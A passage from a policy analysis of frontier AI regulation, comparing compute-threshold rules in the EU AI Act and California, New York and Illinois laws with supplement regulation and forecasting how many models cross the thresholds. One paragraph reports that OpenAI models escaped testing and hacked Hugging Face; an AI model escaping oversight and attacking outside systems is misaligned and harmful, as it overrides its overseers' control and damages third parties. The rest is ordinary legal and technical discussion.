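Thousands of companies make supplements, but only a handful of developers train the most advanced AI models, which should make AI easier to oversee. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may depend on having few firms, and note that companies that supply computing power may be able to detect very large training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes taking advantage of the small number of developers by regulating the large ones rather than particular models or uses. The supplement record therefore probably gives too pessimistic a picture of AI's stricter tier. It may be a better guide to the lighter tier, which includes many smaller companies and those that modify other developers' models.

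The line in supplement law depends on definitions and claims, while some AI laws set a threshold for training compute. Developers can't reduce a model's training compute by rewording a label, so a compute threshold should prevent some of the arguments that the FDA has had about plant extracts. But avoidance and outdated rules may be worse problems than they are for supplements, because developers can aim to stay just below the threshold and technical progress can make it obsolete. Capability thresholds bring back some of the arguments, because people can disagree about how much help with a weapon is too much.

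A capsule stays the same after it leaves the factory, whereas people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools. A model's safety test can therefore go out of date, which makes AI harder to regulate than supplements. However, a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it for every customer at once, which a supplement company can't do with bottles it has already sold. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), people can keep using their copies whatever the developer or the regulator decides.

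The harm from supplements falls mostly on the people who take them. A regulator that waits for evidence can learn from the first injuries, although people are hurt before it acts. If an AI model helped someone start an epidemic, the first incident could be a catastrophe. That is a reason for stricter checks before release than the supplement record alone would justify. But someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any powerful technology. Carpenter warns against adopting the strictest possible rule just because an exercise produced a horrifying result, and says regulators should also consider how people would respond to the danger.

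The AI record is also very short. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) examined California's frontier AI law only a year after legislators passed it. DMAA, one of the stimulants that replaced ephedra, did not appear in supplements until 12 years after DSHEA. A few years without failures under an AI law would therefore be weak evidence that its thresholds work. Early failures would not prove much either if legislators could easily fix them.

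### Four claims to test

The supplement record suggests four claims that evidence about AI could support or undermine.

1. High-risk products appear in the lighter tier. The best way to check this for AI would be to give the same tests of dangerous abilities to models on both sides of a legal line. The claim would gain support if some models below the line performed as well as models that need strict safeguards, and lose it if they consistently fell well short. One alarming model would show that the line can fail but not how often, so testers would need a fair sample. They would also need to know whether the developer had lied, had designed the model to stay below the line, or had simply benefited from better training methods.

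2. Exemptions widen when their use goes unreported. This happened with GRAS ingredients. In AI, supporting evidence would be developers using an exemption for kinds of models that legislators never had in mind, while the regulator had no idea how many were doing so. It would help to compare similar exemptions with and without a reporting rule. If both widened equally, the lack of reports would not be the cause. Unreported uses are hard to count, but Carpenter suggests that regulators could treat the violations they detect as roughly the minimum.

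3. Self-certification favors the certifier. A conflict of interest is not enough to show this. A proper test would compare developers' conclusions with those of independent experts who had the same access to the same models. The claim would gain support if developers repeatedly placed their models below a threshold when the outsiders disagreed, or relaxed a threshold as their models approached it. It would lose support if the outsiders usually agreed, or if developers often put their own models under stricter safeguards at some cost to themselves.

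4. Action after release comes late. For AI, the relevant delay runs from the first good evidence of harm to a remedy that works. It needs a comparison with stricter tiers, which can also be slow. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies five years later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a similar weakness in the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices, where monitoring after sale relies heavily on manufacturers' own reports, although the agency has strong powers to order corrections. The restrictions on Fable are some evidence against the claim, since the government acted soon after Anthropic decided to widen access. But Anthropic is a large, well-known company that could switch its models off. A harder test would be a dangerous model from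 a small developer that thousands of people had already downloaded.

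## How do AI laws decide which models get closer oversight?

The main laws on advanced AI models all start with training compute. The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶, ten times as many. A company with 10,000 AI chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach the EU's threshold in about a month and the states' threshold in nine or ten months.

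A developer can estimate the total before training begins. For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of words it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 60% of the EU's threshold. Doubling both quantities raises the total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵, more than twice the threshold.

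### Why count computing operations?

Compute thresholds entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that made companies tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the three state laws use the same number.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the case for thresholds based on training compute. A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use when it plans the training run, before there is a model to test. Compute can also be measured, and outsiders can partly check the figure, for example by asking the cloud company that rents out the chips. It is a rough guide to capability, since models trained with more compute have generally been able to do more.

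Compute thresholds also spare small firms from closer oversight, at least at first. In 2024 a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and only a handful of companies were developing models in the EU's stricter tier. A university laboratory was unlikely to reach the threshold by accident, and could tell without legal advice whether it had.

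Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, but they do not claim that it measures danger. A model can use a great deal of compute and be harmless, or use little and be very good at one dangerous task. They recommend that tests of the models themselves then help decide what safeguards those models need.

If the filter works like this, catching a harmless product by mistake does less harm than it does with supplements. A company whose supplement counts as a drug may need years of trials before it can sell the product again. A developer whose model crosses a compute threshold can generally still release it, but has to test it, publish documents or report problems. These duties take time and money, but the developer has less reason to stay below the threshold than it would if it risked losing the product.

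### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two thresholds, the lower of which separates "general-purpose" AI models from more specialized ones. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission looks for more than 10²³ operations of training compute and an ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset typically takes about that much compute. The threshold is only a guide, because a model above it may be too specialized to count and a model below it may be general enough.

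A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. A company based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license can skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

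The higher threshold covers models with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, applies this label to any model with "high impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The developer must evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Open-source developers of these models must do the same and lose their exemptions from the basic duties.

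A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notice that its model does not match the most advanced ones and so does not belong in the stricter tier. The developer has the burden of proof, and Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires the Commission to reject arguments that are "not sufficiently substantiated".

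Contesting the label does not delay the extra duties, which apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold. If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the duties end only when it informs the developer.

The Commission can also designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as a systemic risk if it judges that the model matches the most advanced ones in ability or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This lets the EU oversee powerful models more closely even if they took little compute to train. But the Commission has to find out about such a model first, and developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold. The FDA has had the same difficulty with new ingredients that companies certify themselves.

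These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed some other parts of the Act when it amended it in 2026, but according to the National Law Review, the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable.

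The Commission can change the number through a delegated act, without a new law. Under Article 51, it "shall" do so when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. An introductory passage of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the figure as an "initial threshold" that the EU should adjust over time and supplement with capability tests.

It is less clear whether the Commission will change the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But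 in April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

The official text still gave 10²⁵ at the end of July. An agency can leave a power like this unused for a long time. The FDA went 32 years without using its power to make exceptions for supplements that were drugs first.

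### California, New York and Illinois

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training that adjusts the model. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

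The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

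Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn about it.

A large frontier developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does in response. The developer must summarize its risk assessments in its release reports. Every three months, it normally must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. Smaller frontier developers have legal duties too, but the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers.

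SB 53 therefore uses compute and revenue to decide which companies must have capability thresholds, but lets the companies choose the thresholds. The legislature had reason not to set its own, because detailed rules can't keep up with AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

California's threshold is higher than the EU's and more rigid. In the EU, training a model with 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption that the developer can contest and the Commission can bypass. California makes 10²⁶ operations part of its definition of a frontier model, so a highly capable model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations is excluded, while a weak one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ is included.

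Changing the number takes an act of the legislature. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These criteria all favor compute over tests of ability. The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

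New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version instead uses California's definition of a frontier model. It also adopts the $500 million revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

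Switching to a revenue threshold matters most for a startup with rich investors and few customers, because it could spend $300 million training a single model and still not count as large.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of its duties match California's. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a statement, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a register naming those that file.

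A supplement company has to register its factory but not its products, and New York's register of AI developers could have the same gap. The statement must identify the developer, its owners and its contacts. It does not have to list the developer's models, though the office may ask for more information. The office can also write rules to carry out the law, but it can only recommend changes to the 10²⁶ threshold, because that is set in the statute.

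The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed on July 6, 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue tests and also creates a register. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), registration and whistleblower protection begin on January 1, 2027, and large developers have until January 1, 2028, to publish frameworks and arrange audits.

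The main addition is a yearly independent audit. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require one. The developer chooses and pays its auditor, much as food companies choose the experts who certify their ingredients. But Illinois forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. The audit checks compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework perfectly even if the framework was too weak.

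Developers whose models all stay below 10²⁶ operations have no duties under any of the three laws. California and Illinois encourage but do not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models. The states will therefore not know how many models fall just under the threshold, information that could show whether it was set in the wrong place.

| Law | What brings closer oversight | What remains below that line | Who receives reports | Who can change the number | Start |
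|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations (developer may contest), or designation by the Commission | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary for general-purpose models | European Commission | The Commission | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | No duties | Office of Emergency Services | The legislature | January 2026 |
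| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | No duties | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The legislature | January 2027 |
| Illinois Act | Same as California | No duties | Emergency management agency and attorney general | The legislature | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

In all four places, the developer is the first to calculate its own compute. This is a form of self-certification, but it is fairly safe because a false figure is easier to disprove than a company's opinion that its product is harmless.

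The three states' laws may matter well beyond their borders. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that these states account for roughly 40 percent of the American AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the laws have in effect created a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in those states anyway.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not set a threshold. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft bill that would have made large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that it would also have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That could have suspended much of the California and New York laws, and much of the law Illinois adopted the following month.

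On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in all. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), the bill would also start at 10²⁶ operations and would require large developers to publish safety frameworks. The very largest would also have to hire independent organizations, licensed by the Commerce Department, to check their safety practices. Unlike the state laws, the bill would let the federal government adjust the thresholds by rule as the technology changes. It went to two House committees and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

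Another bill, written by the AI developer Anthropic, was circulating in Congress by October. It would set its threshold at 10²⁵, as the EU does. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked that threshold in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to "true frontier companies", but predicted that the bill as written "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

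As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies. Suppose that a training run of 10²⁵ operations cost €40 million in 2024 and that the price of computing halves every two years. The same run would cost €10 million in 2028 and €2.5 million in 2032. Many startups could afford that and would then have to follow rules that legislators wrote with some of the world's richest companies in mind.

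The history of supplements gives another reason to take the objection seriously. The FDA's plan to treat high-dose vitamins as drugs led Congress to take away its power to use dose as a test. A regulator can lose the public support it needs to deal with harmful products if its threshold catches too many harmless ones.

Choosing a replacement for a fixed threshold is harder. A revenue test would exempt the startup, but also any small company with a dangerous model. If regulators instead raised the threshold as frontier models became more powerful, they would keep the group of companies under close oversight small, but would stop closely overseeing models as powerful as the ones that first worried legislators.

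The disagreement is partly about what the threshold is for. If it is meant to pick out the newest and least understood models, Sacks is right that it should rise as frontier models improve. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safe because another company has built a better one. A critic could reply that defenses also improve, and that closely overseeing one more such model achieves little once anyone can download several others.

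Existing laws do not settle whether closer oversight should depend on how a model compares with the most advanced ones or on how much harm it could do. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so its standard should rise as those models improve. California defines catastrophic risk by the number of people hurt and the damage done, regardless of how advanced other models are. But California also requires its Department of Technology to consider whether the law's definition of a frontier model still matches the models at the frontier.

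### Three developers under the EU and California rules

Imagine three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, that offer their models in both the EU and California.

Alder has $8 billion in yearly revenue and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, so it is in the stricter tier everywhere. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations, which may well be before training starts. It must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. In California it is a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarize its risk assessments when it releases the model.

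Birch has $90 million in revenue and trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that this model poses a systemic risk, so Birch has the same extra duties as a company almost ninety times its size. Birch could argue to the Commission that its model is well behind the most advanced ones, and it might have a good case, since Alder used more than seven times as much compute. But Birch would have to comply while it waited for an answer.

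Birch has no duties under California's SB 53. If its next model takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, Birch will become a frontier developer and have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. It won't need a safety framework until its revenue passes $500 million.

Cedar is a small firm that downloads Birch's first model and trains it further on chemistry data, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. A third of Birch's total is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Cedar has used less than half of that, so it has no duties as a provider.

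The same work could make Cedar a provider if Birch had kept its compute secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that when a company can't know or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, it should use a third of 10²⁵ instead, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Cedar is over that threshold. Even as a provider, Cedar would have to document only its own changes and the data it added.

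SB 53 does not cover Cedar, because the original and extra training add up to only 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If Cedar had started from Alder's model instead, the total would be more than 10²⁶ operations, and the result would be a frontier model. But Cedar probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, because the law's definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and Cedar used very little.

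This is sensible if Cedar is building a tool to help students with chemistry homework. But a developer can remove a model's safeguards with much less extra training than Cedar used, and neither the EU's one-third test nor California's 10²⁶ threshold would bring that developer under closer oversight.

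## Does training compute still pick out the most capable models?

Training compute is a less reliable guide to a model's abilities than it was in 2023, when American and European officials chose the thresholds that AI laws now use. Developers have learned to get more out of each operation, so one of the world's best models can fall below some of the thresholds. Computing has also become cheaper, so a growing number of unremarkable models exceed them.

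### How efficiency gains move models below the line

In the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens, roughly two of the six operations are the multiplication and addition that a parameter contributes to a prediction. The other four go into working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

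That is 10 percent below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so the EU would not presume that the model poses a systemic risk. Training it on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take it over the threshold. A round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a program rewards good answers, could also do so. If that round used a fifth as much compute as the original training, the total would be 1.08 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives that one-fifth proportion for R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

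Better algorithms make a much bigger difference over time. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. If that continues, the compute needed for a given ability falls like this:

compute needed after t years = compute needed now ÷ 6ᵗ

The table applies the formula to an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, which is the threshold in the three state laws. The times are for 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second. The last column shows a slower rate for comparison.

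| | Sixfold yearly gain | Time on 10,000 chips | Threefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 9 to 10 months | 10²⁶ |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 7 weeks | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

At the sixfold rate, an ability that today requires training compute at California's threshold would fit under the EU's in about 15 months. At the threefold rate, it would take a little over two years. The difference grows quickly because the gains compound. After three years, training would be 216 times as efficient at the sixfold rate and 27 times as efficient at the threefold rate. The sixfold figure is an average, and the compute needed for a dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly than the compute needed for the abilities that benchmarks measure.

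Training compute can still pick out the *most* capable models even as training becomes more efficient. If all developers adopted the same improvements at the same time, the models trained with the most compute would probably still lead. Models that would once have seemed alarming would fall below a fixed threshold, but the leading models would still exceed it. The leading models could fall below it too if some developers are much more efficient than others, or if reaching the frontier doesn't require a very large training run.

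### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which put them below the states' threshold. Many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, announced this in a social media post. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, explained it in an article mainly about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning.

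According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both statements, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He thinks that as AI research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own progress.

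According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning and other later training. That would rule out one innocent explanation, that Anthropic left this training out.

This is a serious problem for the state laws. A large company with even one model above 10²⁶ still has to publish a safety framework. But California requires release reports only for models above the threshold, so a Claude model below it does not need one, however capable it is. If Kaplan is right about smaller training runs, a new company could catch up with the leaders without meeting the legal definition of a frontier developer.

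The compute threshold may already have mattered in one incident. In 2026, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not cover the hack. Anthropic's McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on a training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so this is one company's explanation of a rival's incident. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, afterwards asked California to strengthen it.

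Anthropic did not name the models that fell below 10²⁶ or give a compute total for any of them. In a reply to backslashN, the forum member Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement, which covered only "most" models, was consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable released models, having used more than 10²⁶. If they did, the states' threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models and misses the next most capable. That would be much better than missing models at random, and good enough if the law is meant to cover only the most advanced models.

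Training compute might not keep picking out the most capable models, though. Nesov considers the possibility that the original Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods have since become about three times as efficient. In that case a developer could now train an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is right at the threshold. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of capability can fall.

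The disclosure also covers only models that Anthropic has released. The company uses stronger models internally and has not disclosed their training compute. The newest of these scored 186.3 in November on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心.

Anthropic had a reason to publicize this, because it has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. But McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than others. That belief is flattering to Anthropic and hard to check without the other companies' figures. If it is correct, the states' threshold is better at identifying capable models from Anthropic's competitors, which need more compute to reach the same level.

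Reaching the frontier is probably still hard for a small company. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion from July to September 2026. At the European Commission's 2024 figure of tens of millions of euros for 10²⁵ operations, a training run of 10²⁶ would have cost hundreds of millions, a small part of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for experiments, generating training data and running models for customers. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A test based on a company's whole computing budget would easily have picked out Anthropic, even if a test based on one training run did not.

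### Why more models keep crossing the threshold

Before Anthropic's disclosure, researchers had mostly worried that compute thresholds would soon cover too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have crossed each threshold by the end of each year. The table gives its median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

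| End of year | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning started with the world's total supply of computing for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assigned 40 percent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions developers had used from 2017 to 2023. In those years, each tenfold range of model sizes had received about ten times as much compute in total as the range below it, so each range contained about the same number of models.

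That pattern explains why the count above a fixed threshold accelerates. In the median forecast, developers release about 15 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one. When the largest training run grows fourfold, the range above the threshold widens by about 60 percent of a factor of ten on a log scale, so roughly nine more models exceed the threshold than in the year before. The medians in the table fit this pattern fairly closely, implying 22 new models above 10²⁵ in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

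A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) arrived at similar numbers. It projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030 (61 and 528). Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

The forecasts could be too low because the database leaves out many less prominent models, which matters more as the threshold falls further behind the frontier. Epoch AI also counts a model and later versions built on it as one, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 appear as a single model, though regulators might count them separately.

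The forecasts could also overstate a regulator's workload. The totals are cumulative, so the 165 models in 2028 include some that developers will have retired long before. Some models will never be sold in Europe or the United States. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual numbers for 2020 to 2023, and every one fell within the forecast range. But they had also used data from those years to build the forecast, which made the test easier than predicting years outside the data.

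In April 2025, estimates put about 30 models above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁶. A year later, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which also pointed to rapid growth. But any current count depends heavily on outside estimates, and McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, so some models that seem to be above 10²⁶ may be below it. If other developers can also reach the frontier with smaller runs, the number of models above 10²⁶ may grow more slowly than either forecast suggests.

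A fixed threshold can be both too broad and too narrow. In 2028, for example, one company might release a customer service model trained with two-year-old methods and 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Another might release a scientific research model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the latest methods, which would be 36 times as efficient if the sixfold rate holds. Matching the research model with the old methods would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ operations, 12 times as many as the customer service model used.

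A threshold of 10²⁶ covers the customer service model but misses the more capable research model. Raising it to 10²⁷ would exempt the customer service model and still miss the research model. Lowering it to 10²⁵ would cover both, along with many others. By Kumar and Manning's medians, a threshold of 10²⁵ would cover about three times as many models as 10²⁶ at the end of 2026, and about twice as many at the end of 2028. No compute threshold can cover the research model without also covering the customer service model. The FDA's potency limits for vitamins had a similar weakness.

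A threshold that covers dozens of unremarkable models does little harm if their developers only have to publish a few documents. If developers also have to pay for outside testing, they face much higher costs and the regulator has much more work. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments could either lighten the duties for less risky models and hire more staff, or exclude some models.

In November 2026, California officials recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, including those whose models fall below the threshold (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state adopted them, the developer of a model just below the threshold would no longer be exempt from every duty, so the threshold's exact position would matter less.

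### What a compute total leaves out

Legislators could account for more efficient pretraining by adjusting the compute threshold every year or two. Epoch AI argues, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, that the bigger difficulty is a change in how developers build models. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers now get much of a model's ability from other methods.

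**Reinforcement learning.** Compute totals normally include reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, even though some seem to add far more ability than others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its o1 model, which was probably based on GPT-4o, scored 77 percent after training to reason through problems. On the hardest questions in a mathematics benchmark, the score rose from 50 to 95 percent.

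Epoch AI's best guess is that o1's extra training took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. An increase that small barely moves a model relative to a compute threshold, even though the model can do much more. Comparing the two models somewhat overstates the effect of training, because o1 also spends longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a clearer case. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

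Progress across the industry sped up at about the time developers turned to these methods. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Many other things also changed in those years, so the timing does not show how much of the acceleration came from reinforcement learning.

Developers can use distillation to train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with help from a much larger model, Behemoth. Most rules count only the operations used to train the student, even though much of what it learns comes from the compute spent on the teacher.

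**Synthetic data and reward models.** Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget. The EU counts such compute, whereas President Biden's order did not. Models now also create whole practice environments. For Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, these included tasks, tools and rules for scoring the answers. Other models, called reward models, judge answers during reinforcement learning. Training and running them can take a lot of compute, which the usual totals leave out.

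A model can become more capable after training ends. It may do better if it has more computing time for each answer, or if it can search the web and run programs. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects a Claude model to tools that make it much better at programming. None of this adds to the model's training compute, so two companies can build products with very different abilities on the same model, and both products will fall on the same side of a training compute threshold.

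Counting all the compute behind a model would create new problems. Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and its developer used it to train a small student model that summarizes emails. If the student's total included the teacher's operations, the student would fall in the stricter tier everywhere. If a developer used one teacher for 20 students, a regulator would also have to decide whether to count the same operations 20 times or divide them among the students. A complete total would still count an hour of effective reinforcement learning the same as an hour of failed training.

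Epoch AI sees much the same practical advantages in compute thresholds as Heim and Koessler did, and it does not conclude that governments should abandon them. It also expected the most advanced abilities to keep appearing among the models with the most compute. The Anthropic disclosure weakens that argument, at least for a threshold as high as 10²⁶, but the practical advantages remain.

### Who checks the figures?

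Developers calculate their own compute totals, and usually nobody outside the company checks them. Only someone who can see the records can easily disprove a false figure, and AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world currently "can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

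Nesov's estimates of Claude's training compute show how far off an informed outsider can be. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but after the disclosure considered a figure about four times lower. Part of the revision came from assuming half as much hardware, and the rest came from a different assumption about numerical precision. Many chips do about twice as many operations a second when they store each number in 8 bits instead of 16, so estimates for the same chips running for the same time can differ by a factor of two.

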